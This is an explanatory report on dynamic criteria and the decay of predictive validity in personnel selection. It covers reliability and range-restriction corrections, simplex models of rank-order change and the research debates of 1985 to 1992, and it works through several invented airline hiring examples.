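# Dynamic criteria and the decay of predictive validity over time

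## What are dynamic criteria and validity decay?

In personnel psychology, a criterion is the outcome a test is meant to predict, usually some measure of job performance. Criteria are dynamic when they change over time. The workforce as a whole may improve or decline, some workers may overtake others, or performance may come to depend less on whatever the test measured. Validity decay occurs when a test predicts less accurately as the time between test and outcome grows, or as people gain experience with the task. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s over how common such changes are, partly because "dynamic" has several meanings and partly because noisy measurements and shrinking samples can make validity appear to decay when it hasn't.

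### A hiring example

Suppose an airline hires people to sell tickets by telephone. Each applicant has a structured interview, in which interviewers ask everyone the same questions and score the answers on a fixed scale. A year later, a supervisor rates each new agent's work. The interview score is the *predictor*, the supervisor's rating is the *criterion*, and the *validity coefficient* is the correlation between the two across agents. A coefficient of 0 means the interview didn't help distinguish good agents from bad ones, while 1 means the ratings rise in a straight line with the interview scores. If the coefficient is .42, agents who scored one standard deviation above average in the interview will have ratings that average .42 standard deviations above the mean.

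The figure of .42 is realistic. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives it as the average validity of structured interviews for overall job performance, the highest of some two dozen predictors. Years of job experience had an average validity of .07. Even the best of these predictors explains only about 18 per cent of the variance in performance (the square of .42). Validity also varies widely between settings. On the same estimates, a structured interview's validity would be below .18 in roughly one setting in ten.

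### Reliability, range restriction and the correction for attenuation

Sackett and colleagues estimated that .42 by correcting raw correlations for error in the performance ratings and, where they thought it justified, for the narrow range of people in the samples. Either problem can grow over time and be mistaken for validity decay.

*Reliability* is the proportion of variance in observed scores that comes from true differences among people rather than from errors of measurement. Gottfredson (1991) takes this definition from classical test theory in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*. A supervisor's rating reflects the agent's work, but also the supervisor's leniency and which calls the supervisor happened to overhear. One way to estimate this error is to measure how closely two supervisors agree about the same worker. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater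 Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found an interrater reliability of .65 overall, with .57 for managerial jobs and .68 for the rest.

Random error in the ratings has nothing to do with the interview, so it can only dilute the correlation between them. The *correction for attenuation* estimates what the correlation would be if the criterion contained no error:

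corrected validity = observed validity ÷ √(reliability of the criterion)

With an observed correlation of .34 and a reliability of .65, that is .34 ÷ .806 = .42.

A fuller version also divides by the square root of the predictor's reliability. Selection researchers usually omit this step because an employer has to choose among applicants using the interview scores it has, errors included. The result depends heavily on the reliability figure used for the performance ratings. An earlier meta-analysis, *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, put the agreement between supervisors at .52, which raises the same observed .34 to .47.

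Running the formula backwards shows how less reliable ratings can make validity appear to fall. If the true correlation between interview and performance stays at .42, the observed validity will be .35 among ordinary agents, whose ratings have a reliability of .68. Among those who have since become managers, whose ratings have a reliability of .57, it will be .32. Validity appears to fall by .03 with promotion, although no one's standing has changed and the interview is as good as it was. The drop is small, but a criterion that grew much less reliable over time would produce a larger one.

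Unreliability also puts a ceiling on the *stability coefficient*, the correlation between the same performance measure taken at two times, and on the equivalent correlation for tests. Peterson, Hanson and Wolfe (1996), in *The Estimation of Incremental Validity in an Employment Setting*, a literature review for the US Navy, cite a study of adults who took a personality questionnaire twice, two years apart. The average correlation between the two sittings was .50, the same as the correlation over two weeks, so what the questionnaire measured reliably had hardly changed in two years.

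*Range restriction* means that scores vary less in the sample than in the applicant pool where the employer intends to use the test. If the airline hires only applicants with excellent interviews, its agents will all have nearly the same interview score, and such small differences cannot account for much of the variation in their work. Over time, weak agents quit or are fired and strong ones are promoted, so the agents still answering phones after five years are more alike than the original group. Their validity coefficient will usually be lower than if everyone had stayed.

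Range restriction can also be corrected for, though specialists disagree about when to do so. Sackett and colleagues distinguish predictive studies, which test applicants and collect performance data later, from concurrent studies, which test people already in the job. Range restriction can be severe in predictive studies but is usually slight in concurrent ones. Earlier meta-analyses nevertheless applied a correction derived from predictive studies to both kinds, even though about 80 per cent of the studies were concurrent. Undoing this helped lower the estimated validity of general cognitive ability tests from .51 to .31. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) disputed the reasoning in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. Whichever side is right, the choice of corrections can change a coefficient substantially, so anyone who compares early with late validities ought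 to check first whether both were corrected in the same way.

### Ghiselli's dynamic dimension

The idea of dynamic criteria goes back to *Dimensional Problems of Criteria*, in which Ghiselli (1956) objected to the habit of judging a selection test by its simple correlation with a single criterion variable. He argued that such a correlation ignores three facts. Different measures of performance taken at the same time may reflect different underlying factors (static dimensionality), performance on the criterion changes over time (dynamic dimensionality), and two people may be equally good at a job for different reasons and in different ways.

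Inn, Hulin and Tucker (1972), in *Three Sources of Criterion Variance*, looked for all of this in the records of 184 airline telephone reservations agents. They had eleven measures for each agent in each of five consecutive months, including revenue per shift, calls answered, accuracy of computer entries and lateness. They found more than one dimension in every respect that Ghiselli had named, but did not claim that the particular pattern would hold elsewhere. They also illustrated how a summary score can hide change. If a new employee concentrates on quality and scores 5 for quality and 1 for quantity, then later turns to quantity and reverses the scores, the total is 6 both times.

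This matters in practice because employers seldom check their tests against performance over a whole career. Gottfredson notes that the manuals of two large American government test batteries used training performance as the criterion, which critics came to regard as a poor substitute for job performance. An employer who validates a test on trainees or first-year staff and then uses it for a decade is assuming that early validity lasts. Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990), in *Adding a Dimension*, warn that estimates of a test's economic value may be seriously wrong if they assume that early validity continues beyond the period observed.

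The standard estimate of a test's value is proportional to its validity, summed over the years a new worker stays. If the airline's interview keeps its validity of .42 for four years, the total is 1.68. If its validity instead runs .42, .32, .22 and .12 (invented numbers), the total is 1.08, and the airline has overvalued the interview by more than half by assuming constant validity. Hulin and colleagues suggest that employers may need to retest their staff from time to time or make more modest claims for long-term prediction.

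Tests of AI agents raise the same question of whether an early score still predicts later behavior. A developer may measure how readily a model cooperates in a game before release, then rely on the result for months while engineers update the model, users give it new tasks, and other agents enter and leave its environment.

### Three meanings of "dynamic"

For nearly thirty years after Ghiselli's article, writers could use the term "dynamic criterion" to mean quite different things. In 1985 Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander separated three meanings: a change in the group's average performance, a change in the validity coefficient, and a change in the rank order of workers on the criterion. They themselves thought much of the evidence for dynamic criteria was weak. The table illustrates the distinction with invented monthly ticket sales for five agents in their first year and three alternative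 versions of a later year.

| Agent | Interview score | First-year sales | Later sales: only the average changes | Later sales: only validity changes | Later sales: only rank order changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 20 | 40 | 35 | 10 |
| Ben | 2 | 10 | 30 | 2 | 30 |
| Cara | 3 | 40 | 60 | 38 | 20 |
| Dan | 4 | 30 | 50 | 36 | 50 |
| Eve | 5 | 50 | 70 | 39 | 40 |
| **Average sales** | | 30 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
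| **Validity of interview** | | .80 | .80 | .42 | .80 |
| **Order, best to worst** | | Eve, Cara, Dan, Ada, Ben | same | same | Dan, Eve, Ben, Cara, Ada |

If every agent sells twenty more tickets a month, perhaps because they have all learned the booking system, only the average changes. The interview predicts who will outsell whom exactly as well as before. Even a steep learning curve is therefore not evidence of validity decay.

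In the version where only rank order changes, all five agents change places and the stability coefficient is only .30, yet the interview's validity is still .80. This is possible because the interview predicted only part of performance, and the reshuffling occurred in the rest. If a predictor has validity *r* at both times, the stability coefficient cannot fall below 2*r*² − 1, which is .28 for a validity of .80. For a more realistic validity of .42, the limit is −.65, so the order of workers could in principle largely reverse while the interview predicted as well as before. An employer who checked only the interview's validity would not notice the reshuffling, but choosing supervisors by their first-year sales would lead to some bad choices.

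The average can stay the same during such a reshuffling, so Hofmann, Jacobs and Baratta, in *Dynamic Criteria and the Measurement of Change*, urged researchers to study how each person changes and how those changes differ between people. They found systematic trends over time in the performance of individual insurance salespeople.

The figures in that column had to be contrived to make validity change alone. Ben's sales have collapsed and the other four agents are bunched together, but everyone keeps the same rank. The ordinary correlation coefficient depends on the distances between scores as well as their order, so it drops from .80 to .42. A correlation computed on ranks would not have changed. Real data will rarely look like this. Peterson and colleagues, writing about changes in people's test scores, treat a change in rank order as the only kind that affects validity, and this is sound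 as a working rule. A large fall in validity therefore usually requires workers to change rank, but they can change rank without causing such a fall. Much of the later dispute is about how far changes in rank order can be taken as evidence of falling validity. In particular, it concerns how far one can infer a decline in what tests can predict from the simplex, a pattern in which performance correlates most strongly between neighbouring occasions.

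### Three clocks

Saying that validity falls "over time" is still ambiguous, because "time" can mean at least three things. It can mean the age of the test score, counted from when the applicant took the test or interview. It can mean tenure, the worker's experience in the job. It can also mean calendar time, since the job itself changes for novices and veterans alike when the airline installs new software or its customers start to buy their tickets elsewhere.

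The age of a score matters if people change after the test. Peterson and colleagues took up this question because scores from a second sitting of the ASVAB, the test battery that the American armed forces give to applicants, had predicted later success better than scores from the first. Abilities might have changed between sittings, so that the newer score better reflected current ability, or they might have stayed the same and been measured with less error the second time. The literature did not settle which explanation was right, but Peterson and colleagues doubted that ageing scores were the main cause, since young adults' true ranking on most cognitive abilities barely changes in a year or two.

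Tenure can alter validity even when a person's abilities stay the same. A new agent has to work out how to handle an unusual fare, while an agent with three years' experience may do it from habit, so the two may draw on different abilities. Calendar time also affects performance, and some of its effects are seasonal, as in the work of farmers, lifeguards and ski instructors, which Inn and colleagues mention. Their airline records ran from November to March, so a change in an agent's sales between December and February might partly reflect two more months of practice and partly the end of the Christmas travel season.

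When a person takes a test and starts work the same day, the age of the test score, the person's tenure and the calendar date all advance together. The age of the score equals tenure plus any wait between the test and the first day of work, and the calendar date equals the starting date plus tenure. A study that follows a single intake with no waiting period therefore cannot separate the effects of the three, however large its sample. Researchers have to design studies that can. They can retest people already in the job, which resets the age of the score without changing tenure but gives people practice on the test. They can also compare workers who waited different lengths of time before starting, or compare intakes from different years at the same tenure, so that the calendar date varies while experience stays fixed.

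Concurrent studies, which dominate the selection literature, collect test scores and performance at about the same time, so even a large number of them adds little to our knowledge of how well old scores predict performance. The remedy for a decline in validity also depends on its cause. Retesting the staff will correct a forecast that is out of date because people changed, but if the work now demands something the test never measured, a new score on the same test will be no better than the old one.

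## Do workers keep their rank order over time?

Workers mostly keep their rank order from one year to the next, but the longer the gap between two measurements, the less similar the rankings are. Researchers have found this in nearly every long record of performance. They disagree about whether a worker's early rank eventually stops predicting later rank or always predicts it to some degree, and about whether a hiring test must lose validity as workers change rank. A single stability coefficient isn't enough to answer either question, because the answers depend on how the coefficients change as the gap grows.

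### The simplex

Suppose the airline records each agent's sales every year. The yearly figures form a *simplex* if the correlation between two distant years equals the product of the correlations along the way. For any three periods i, j and k, in that order,

r(i,k) = r(i,j) × r(j,k)

If sales correlate .90 between the first and second years and .90 between the second and third, then they must correlate .81 between the first and third. The correlation falls as the years get further apart.

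*Continuity in Intellectual Growth from 12 Months to 9 Years* (Humphreys and Davey, 1988) traces the idea to research on children's intelligence. In 1939 Anderson noticed that children's test scores correlated highly from one year to the next but progressively less over longer gaps. A child who retakes a test passes most of the old items and a few new ones, so successive scores overlap. Anderson showed that this pattern would arise if each year's gain were unrelated to the child's score at the start of that year. Guttman described the pattern as a formal model, the simplex, in 1954, though he applied it to tests taken on a single occasion and ordered by complexity, from the clerical checking of numbers to arithmetic reasoning. In 1960 Humphreys applied it to people's scores on successive trials as they learned a task, which brought it into the study of performance.

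A simple process generates the rule. Express each agent's performance in period t as a standard score, z(t), the distance from the group average in standard deviations. Suppose that a fraction *a* of each agent's standing carries over from one period to the next, and that the rest is new:

z(t) = a × z(t−1) + e(t)

The term e(t) stands for whatever changes an agent's standing in that period, such as an illness or a newly learned sales technique, and it is unrelated to the agent's performance in any earlier period. Applying the equation twice connects period 3 to period 1:

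z(3) = a × z(2) + e(3) = a² × z(1) + a × e(2) + e(3)

Since e(2) and e(3) are uncorrelated with z(1), only the first term connects periods 1 and 3, and their correlation is a². Each further period multiplies the correlation by *a* again. With *a* at .90, performance in period 1 correlates .90, .81, .73 and .66 with performance in periods 2 to 5. The new change in each period accounts for only 1 − a², or 19 per cent, of the variance, but after four such changes, period 1 explains about 43 per cent of the variance in period 5.

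In a simplex, early performance affects later performance only through the periods between them. The *partial correlation* between periods 1 and 3, which is the correlation that remains among agents who performed equally well in period 2, is therefore zero:

r(1,3 given 2) = [r(1,3) − r(1,2) × r(2,3)] ÷ √[(1 − r(1,2)²) × (1 − r(2,3)²)] = (.81 − .81) ÷ .19 = 0

If sales followed a simplex and the airline measured them perfectly, a manager choosing a supervisor could ignore every year of sales but the latest. An agent who had climbed from the bottom to the middle would have the same prospects as one who had slipped from the top to the middle.

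Rank order can shift in this way even when measurement is nearly perfect. Humphreys and Davey use height as an example. Tape measurements contain very little error, but height at age 8 correlates only .80 with height at 17 among girls, and .84 among boys, because children grow at different times and rates. The correlations between heights at successive ages resemble a simplex.

### Measurement error and the quasi-simplex

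Performance records contain far more error than measurements of height. If each year's sales figures have a reliability of .80, every correlation between two different years shrinks to .80 of its true value. The series .90, .81, .73, .66 becomes .72, .65, .58, .52. Psychologists call this pattern a *quasi-simplex*, meaning that the true scores form a simplex but are measured with error.

The partial correlation between periods 1 and 3 is no longer zero. Using unrounded figures, it is (.648 − .72²) ÷ (1 − .72²), or about .27, because sales in period 2 are now only an approximate measure of how good an agent was in that period. If two agents had the same sales in period 2 but one sold much more in period 1, that agent was probably also better in period 2 but had some bad luck. The manager should therefore look at both periods, even though true performance in period 1 has no direct effect on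 period 3.

Three periods are enough to estimate the reliability of the middle one if the underlying process is a simplex. The estimate is r(1,2) × r(2,3) ÷ r(1,3), which here gives .72 × .72 ÷ .648 = .80. The method can't estimate reliability for the first and last periods, because each has a neighbour on only one side. When Humphreys and Davey fitted the model to children's test scores, they had to assume that the first and last reliabilities equalled those of the adjacent occasions.

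If reliability and the carry-over a are constant, the observed correlation across a gap of k periods is reliability × aᵏ. Personality and intelligence researchers had long fitted exponential curves like this to their correlations. Levin (1993), in *Stability coefficients in longitudinal studies*, showed that such a curve is mathematically equivalent to a quasi-simplex whose reliability and other statistical properties stay the same over time. Researchers who fit an exponential curve to stability coefficients therefore assume a quasi-simplex, which implies that the correlation approaches zero as the gap grows.

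Researchers disagreed over whether workers' rank order really changes over time or only appears to change because of error. In 1985, Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander attributed the apparent changes to restriction of range and to what they called temporal unreliability. Austin, Humphreys and Hulin replied that calling a decline in correlations over time "temporal unreliability" does not explain it. Peterson and colleagues, who summarise the exchange, also report the objections that Barrett and his co-authors used statistical tests with little power and compared correlations two at a time instead of examining the whole matrix.

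Austin and his colleagues had the stronger argument. If reliability is constant, random error lowers the correlations equally at every time gap. If the agents' true order never changed, sales with a reliability of .80 would correlate .80 between neighbouring years and .80 between years a decade apart. Error alone could produce a steady decline only if reliability fell from year to year, which researchers can check. The objection about statistical power is also sound. Among 50 workers, a correlation of .65 has a standard error of about .08, so a study of that size has little chance of distinguishing it from .72. A matrix in which the correlations shrink at every step away from the diagonal is much stronger evidence than any single comparison.

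### A permanent component in performance

A decline with distance does not have to continue to zero. Suppose that half of the variance in performance comes from a permanent trait, such as a talent for talking to strangers, and that the other half comes from circumstances whose influence carries over at a rate of .80 per period. The correlation at a gap of k periods is then

r(k) = .50 + .50 × .80ᵏ

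The table compares this model with the simplex, first for true performance and then for sales figures with a reliability of .80.

| Gap in periods | Simplex, true performance | Permanent trait, true performance | Simplex, observed | Permanent trait, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .90 | .90 | .72 | .72 |
| 2 | .81 | .82 | .65 | .66 |
| 3 | .73 | .76 | .58 | .60 |
| 4 | .66 | .70 | .52 | .56 |
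| 10 | .35 | .55 | .28 | .44 |
| 20 | .12 | .51 | .10 | .40 |

The models are practically indistinguishable at gaps of one and two periods. At a gap of two, the observed correlations differ by less than .01, and a researcher would need something like 20,000 workers to tell the models apart. At a gap of ten, the difference is .16, which a researcher could probably detect with 200 workers. A long study of a few hundred people is therefore more useful for this purpose than a short study of many thousands.

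The partial correlation doesn't help much to distinguish the models either. With perfect measurement it would be .05 under the permanent-trait model and zero under the simplex, but ordinary measurement error raises it to about .27 in a simplex, far more than the .05 difference between the models. A researcher who wrongly applied the simplex formula for reliability to three years of data from the permanent-trait model would get .79 instead of the correct .80, and would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

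Humphreys and Davey warn that failure to reject the simplex does not prove that changes are independent of earlier standing, because other models of true scores can produce similar correlations. Their own results show how sensitive the statistical tests are to the assumed sample size. They fitted a simplex to published correlations between mental test scores of twins whom researchers in Louisville had tested repeatedly through childhood. There was no single correct sample size, because the number of children differed from one correlation to the next and both members of a twin pair often contributed. For the ages from 9 months to 9 years, the misfit statistic was 53.7 if they assumed 275 children and 63.5 if they assumed 325. The cutoff for rejecting the model at the 5 per cent level was 61.6, so they could reject the simplex only if they assumed the larger sample.

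By one estimate, children's true relative intelligence correlates about .97 from one school year to the next. In a simplex, that compounds to a correlation of .74 over ten years, which is low enough for many children to change rank.

A third possibility is that workers' performance follows different but regular courses. Hofmann, Jacobs and their co-workers found such courses among professional baseball players in 1992 and studied insurance salespeople a year later. In both groups the form of the change differed from person to person, and such differences cause people to change rank.

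Steady individual trends also produce correlations that decline as periods get further apart. Suppose agents' yearly improvement has a standard deviation of .30 (in units of the spread in starting levels) and is unrelated to their starting level. First-period performance then correlates .96 with performance one period later and .64 with performance four periods later. But the manager's best forecast differs from the one in a simplex, because if two agents are level in year 2, the one who was behind in year 1 is improving faster and will be ahead in year 3. The partial correlation between years 1 and 3, controlling for year 2, is therefore negative, whereas it is zero in an error-free simplex and positive when each worker has a permanent trait.

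If the strongest starters also improve fastest, workers' rank order may hardly change. Peterson and colleagues point out that scores can then rise a great deal between two measurements while the stability coefficient stays high, which does not fit the simplex.

### The evidence from performance records

Henry and Hulin brought the simplex to wide attention in personnel psychology with a 1987 article on professional baseball players. The correlations between players' performance in different seasons followed the simplex pattern. Henry and Hulin concluded that employers were not justified in assuming that tests stay valid over the long term. Baseball is unusual, however, because clubs release weak players quickly. This restricts the range of performance among players with long records, and small differences are easily reversed.

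Three years later, Hulin and colleagues looked for the same decline across many kinds of performance. They collected studies that had followed the same people over time and reported at least three correlations. From these they took 23 sequences of repeated measurements of the same performance or ability, and for each sequence they fitted a straight line to the correlations between the first measurement and all the later ones. All 23 lines sloped downward. On average, the size of a coefficient correlated −.94 with its position in the sequence.

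This consistency is impressive, and selective publication probably doesn't explain it, since, as Hulin and colleagues note, few of the original researchers were interested in trends over time. But −.94 measures how regular the decline was, not how large. A sequence of .90, .89, .88 would give −1. Nor can the figure distinguish a simplex from a permanent trait. The first four true correlations in the permanent-trait model above (.90, .82, .76, .70) correlate with their position more strongly than −.99, although that series levels off at .50.

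Not all 23 sequences were about work. Many came from research on the growth of intelligence, in which children's relative standing changes faster than adults', and others came from laboratory tasks that people practised repeatedly. The samples also include professional baseball players, so the analysis is probably not fully independent of the 1987 article. The wider literature that Hulin and colleagues cite does include long occupational records, such as engineers' salaries over 20 years and scientists' output over five decades.

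They also corrected the sequences, where they could, for differences in reliability and in the spread of scores, and the decline became steeper in 22 of the 23. Part of this steepening arises because the correction for attenuation enlarges the coefficients and therefore the falls between them. Dividing every coefficient by .85, for example, turns a fall of .20 into one of .24. But if the later measurements had been much less reliable than the early ones, the correction would have made the fall smaller. The result therefore counts against the idea that growing measurement error caused the decline.

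Hulin and colleagues usually substituted the correlation between adjacent trials because few of the studies they collected reported reliabilities. Real change between trials also lowers that correlation, so it underestimates reliability and makes the corrected decline too steep.

Better evidence on jobs comes from *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency* (2005), a meta-analysis of employees' job performance by Sturman, Cheramie and Cashen that separated measurement error from real change. They use "stability" for the correlation between true performance at two times, with the effect of measurement error removed. They use "temporal consistency" for the raw correlation, which this report calls the stability coefficient.

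The stability of workers' true performance over one year ranged from .67 to .85, depending on the complexity of the job and on whether performance was measured by supervisors' judgments or objective records. Test–retest reliability was .83 for supervisors' judgments in simple jobs and .50 for objective records in complex ones. The raw correlation between one year and the next is the product of reliability and stability, so it should lie between .34 (.50 × .67) and .71 (.83 × .85). If a company finds a correlation of .40 between two years of sales, its workers' true rank order may therefore have changed rather little.

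Supervisors' ratings are more reliable than sales figures because a supervisor's opinion of someone tends to persist, while sales in a complex job depend on a few large deals and a good deal of luck. The .83 for ratings also leaves out disagreement between supervisors, which is why it is higher than the interrater reliability of .65 given earlier. A lenient supervisor will probably be lenient again next year, which makes the ratings consistent without making them accurate.

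In the meta-analysis, correlations fell as the interval between measurements grew, but they approached a value above zero. In a strict simplex, they would keep falling toward zero. With a one-year stability of .67, the true correlation would be .14 after five years and .02 after ten. Even with a stability of .85, it would drop to .20 after ten years. The levelling off therefore fits better with a permanent component in workers' standing. The departure of weak workers is unlikely to have caused it, since range restriction would normally lower long-term correlations.

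Still, the stable part of a worker's record may reflect circumstances rather than traits. A salesperson who keeps a rich territory for ten years will have high sales throughout, and a supervisor with a settled opinion of a worker can keep giving similar ratings. To separate the effects of traits and circumstances, researchers would have to follow people who changed territory or supervisor.

The pattern of correlations doesn't establish the cause of the change either. Humphreys and Davey caution that a standard factor analysis of a simplex will always produce several factors, even if a single attribute underlies all the scores and people only change their standing on it. Inn and colleagues found more than one dimension of change across the five months of their airline records, but this may not mean that the agents' work drew on different abilities in March than in November. Sturman (2007),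 in *The Past, Present, and Future of Dynamic Performance Research*, reviewed the theories that might explain such changes and found them "far from providing an unambiguous understanding".

### The military academy exception

Butler and McCauley (1987) found almost no decline when they examined students' grades over four years at an American military academy. Grades in different years correlated highly, and about as highly for distant years as for adjacent ones. Aptitude tests and high school rank also predicted grades about as well in the fourth year as in the first, whereas studies at civilian colleges had repeatedly found a decline. The article's title places the study at the United States Military Academy (West Point), but Peterson and colleagues describe it as a study of the Air Force Academy.

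Butler and McCauley suggested that the institution might explain the findings, since a military academy differs greatly from a civilian college. This is plausible, because cadets' experiences would differ less if they followed much the same programme under the same discipline. Humphreys called the findings puzzling and suspected a simpler cause. He told Peterson and colleagues that the findings would make sense if the grades were cumulative averages rather than separate averages for each year.

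A calculation shows how much difference this could make. It assumes annual grades that follow the quasi-simplex above, with observed correlations of .72, .65 and .58 at gaps of one, two and three years. It also assumes an aptitude test whose validity falls from .40 in the first year to .29 in the fourth. The calculation then replaces each year's grades with the average of all grades up to that year, weighting every year equally.

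| Year | First-year grades with that year's grades | First-year grades with cumulative average | Validity of test for that year's grades | Validity of test for cumulative average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | .40 | .40 |
| 2 | .72 | .93 | .36 | .41 |
| 3 | .65 | .88 | .32 | .40 |
| 4 | .58 | .85 | .29 | .40 |

The cumulative averages correlate highly because they share grades. A student's four-year average includes the first-year grades, so it can't differ very much from the first-year average. Using cumulative averages also makes the decline in validity disappear. Later grades are less related to the test, but averaging over more courses removes some of the random error, and in this example the two effects almost cancel out.

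The invented figures reproduce both of Butler and McCauley's findings, so Humphreys's suspicion is worth taking seriously, but they don't prove him right. Peterson and colleagues call the grades annual and mention no reanalysis that would settle the matter. The same caution applies to any employer who judges staff by running totals, such as career sales, because these make both workers' rank order and the hiring test's validity look more stable than they are.

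### Whether a hiring test must lose validity as ranks shift

As in the invented ticket sales, workers can change rank while a test's validity stays the same. In a simplex, how validity changes depends on how the test is related to performance. Suppose the airline's test correlates .40 with performance in period 1 and is related to later performance only through that link. With a carry-over of .90, its validity falls to .36 in period 2, .32 in period 3, .29 in period 4 and .26 in period 5.

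Now suppose that performance depends partly on the permanent trait described earlier, and that the test predicts performance only because it measures that trait. The trait correlates .71 (the square root of .50) with performance in every period. A test that correlates .57 with the trait therefore has a validity of .40 (.57 × .71) in period 1 and in every later period.

Validity can even stay constant in a strict simplex. If a test starts with a validity of .40 and the carry-over between periods is .90, then .36 carries over to the next period. A correlation of just .09 between the test and the new change in each period supplies the missing .04. A simplex requires the new change to be unrelated to earlier performance, but not to everything an employer could have measured before hiring. A test that identified people who go on learning might well have a correlation of that size with later changes.

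In a 1989 comment on Henry and Hulin's baseball article, Ackerman accepted that people's scores on successive trials of a task form a simplex, but denied that this automatically implies a decline in the validity of ability tests. He rejected Henry and Hulin's treatment of early performance as if it were an ability test, which turns the first row of a performance matrix (.90, .81, .73, .66) into a series of falling validity coefficients. He also argued that practice may narrow the differences between people and so account for part of any decline. He cited studies in which the validity of some abilities rose with practice, and explained this finding with a theory of skill learning.

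Henry and Hulin replied in the same year. They defended their use of early performance and said that a meta-analysis then in progress was finding declines everywhere. They also objected that some of Ackerman's data were cross-sectional. Such data come from different people at each stage of experience, so they cannot show whether individuals changed rank.

In the finished meta-analysis, Hulin and colleagues moderated the claim slightly. They argued that first-trial performance hardly differs from a job sample (a trial of the actual work that an employer gives applicants before hiring), not that it is identical to an ability test. They also analysed the performance sequences separately from those based on ability tests.

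Much of this disagreement comes from the definition of ability. Hulin and colleagues define it as the relevant skills and knowledge a person currently has. On that definition, an agent's telephone sales in the first week are a good measure of ability, but the measure goes out of date as the agent learns. If ability means a more general capacity that affects how people perform many tasks, one week's sales are a poor measure of it, and the capacity may continue to affect performance long after that week's sales have stopped predicting it. Peterson and colleagues saw no compelling reason to prefer either side.

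Ackerman was right about the logic, since in the examples above workers change places and validity falls in some cases but stays constant in others. Henry and Hulin's argument is most convincing for job samples. An employer who ranks applicants by a day of trial work is using something very close to first-period performance, so the ranking should lose predictive power about as fast as first-period performance does. The performance matrix alone cannot show whether an aptitude test or an interview will lose validity, because it contains no information about whether the scores correlate with later changes in performance. Researchers have to correlate the scores themselves with performance in each period.

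## Do selection tests predict late performance worse than early performance?

Selection tests usually predict late performance worse than early performance on laboratory tasks and in college courses. This is much less certain for jobs, because few researchers had tracked how well a hiring test predicted job performance over several years when psychologists argued over the question between 1985 and 1992. The psychologists first disagreed about how to distinguish a real fall in validity from chance and poor measurement. Later they also disagreed about how large the fall was and whether results from laboratories and classrooms apply to employers.

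### The 1985 reanalysis

In *The Concept of Dynamic Criteria*, Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander reexamined the published research on changing performance. They compared pairs of validity coefficients from different times and tested whether each difference was statistically significant (larger than chance alone would usually produce). They attributed most of the apparent changes to unreliability and range restriction.

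Both problems can lower validity, but they have to be severe to lower it by much. Suppose the raw correlation between the airline's interview and its supervisors' ratings falls from .34 for new agents to .21 a few years later. Validity is proportional to the square root of the criterion's reliability, so if unreliable ratings were the only cause, their reliability would have to drop from .65 to about .25. Two supervisors rating the same agent would then hardly agree. If range restriction were the only cause, every agent with a below-average interview score would have to leave.

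A combination of the two is more plausible. If reliability dropped to .45 and the lowest-scoring quarter of agents left, validity would also fall to .21. Barrett and his co-authors were therefore right that a researcher who sees validity fall should check for both problems. But these are only possible causes, and researchers need the reliabilities and standard deviations from each period to tell whether they were large enough to explain the fall in a given study.

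A researcher can also rule out departures as the reason validity falls within the study by analysing only workers with complete records. The same people then appear in every period, so their interview scores have the same spread throughout. However, the results apply only to those who stayed.

### Statistical power

Two of the objections in Austin, Humphreys and Hulin's 1989 reply apply directly to validity: that the significance tests had little power, and that pairwise comparisons ignore the rest of the matrix.

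The *power* of a significance test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Consider a test with a true validity of .30 for early performance and .20 for late performance, in a sample of 100 workers whose early and late performance correlate .60. To compare the two coefficients, a researcher first converts each to Fisher's z, a transformation that makes the sampling error of a correlation roughly normal:

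z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

The validities become .310 and .203, a difference of .107. Since both coefficients come from the same people, their sampling errors are also related, with a correlation of about .58 in this case. The standard error of the difference is

√[2 × (1 − .58) ÷ (100 − 3)] = .093

The true difference is therefore only 1.15 standard errors, but the usual 5 per cent significance test requires an observed difference of 1.96. Because of sampling error, the observed difference will exceed that threshold in about 21 per cent of studies. In the other 79 per cent, researchers will find no significant change, although the selection test has lost a third of its validity. A study would need about 580 workers to have 80 per cent power.

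If every test lost .10 of its validity, about 21 of 100 such comparisons would be significant, compared with about 5 if validity never changed. Most changes would therefore be nonsignificant in either case. This weakens Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander's case against dynamic criteria, but it isn't evidence that validity falls.

If a test's validity is recorded six times and falls every time, the pattern can be informative even if no two neighbouring coefficients differ significantly. With no real trend and unrelated errors, six coefficients would come out in exactly descending order in only one of 720 studies on average. The errors are related, however, because neighbouring periods have the same workers and similar performance scores. If a sample's early validity happens to be too high, the error can fade gradually over later periods and look like a steady decline, while an early validity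 that is too low can produce what looks like a steady rise. A smooth trend in one sample is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and it matters more whether trends go the same way across many samples.

Barrett and Alexander published a rejoinder to Austin and his colleagues later in 1989 and were still disputing the evidence for decline in 1992. Peterson and colleagues reviewed the debate while it was going on and found no consensus. Some researchers believed that nearly all ability tests lose validity, some that hardly any do, and others that it depends on the ability and the task.

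### Hulin, Henry and Noon's meta-analysis

Hulin and colleagues tried to settle the question by combining trends from many studies. They were also challenging the broader view of Schmidt and Hunter, who had argued in the 1970s and 1980s that cognitive ability tests are valid in practically every job and organisation, and that most of the variation between studies came from small samples, unreliable measures and restricted range. Researchers had examined whether validity carries over across groups of people, jobs and employers, but had seldom asked whether it carries over from year to year.

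Hulin and colleagues found 41 articles with 77 sequences of correlations. Of these, 54 were correlations between a test and later performance, and the other 23 were the performance and ability records whose decline the previous section described. They left out studies that reported only two validities, and several that showed their results only as a graph. The test-validity sequences lasted from 8 minutes to nearly 22 years. The predictors ranged from simple reaction time to general intelligence, and the criteria ranged from tracking a moving target on a device called a pursuit rotor to flying an aircraft.

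They fitted a line to each sequence, as they did for the performance records, and took the difference between the line's two ends. This uses all the coefficients, so it depends less on an unusual first or last value than subtracting the last coefficient from the first would. Validity declined in 44 of the 54 sequences, and the average fall was .15.

If validity were as likely to rise as to fall, the chance of at least 44 declines in 54 independent sequences would be about 2 in a million. The sequences were not fully independent, because studies with several tests contributed one sequence per test, all based on the same people's performance. But even if the 54 counted as only 18 independent sequences, 15 of which declined, the chance would still be about 4 in 1,000, so the direction of the trend in these studies is hard to attribute to luck.

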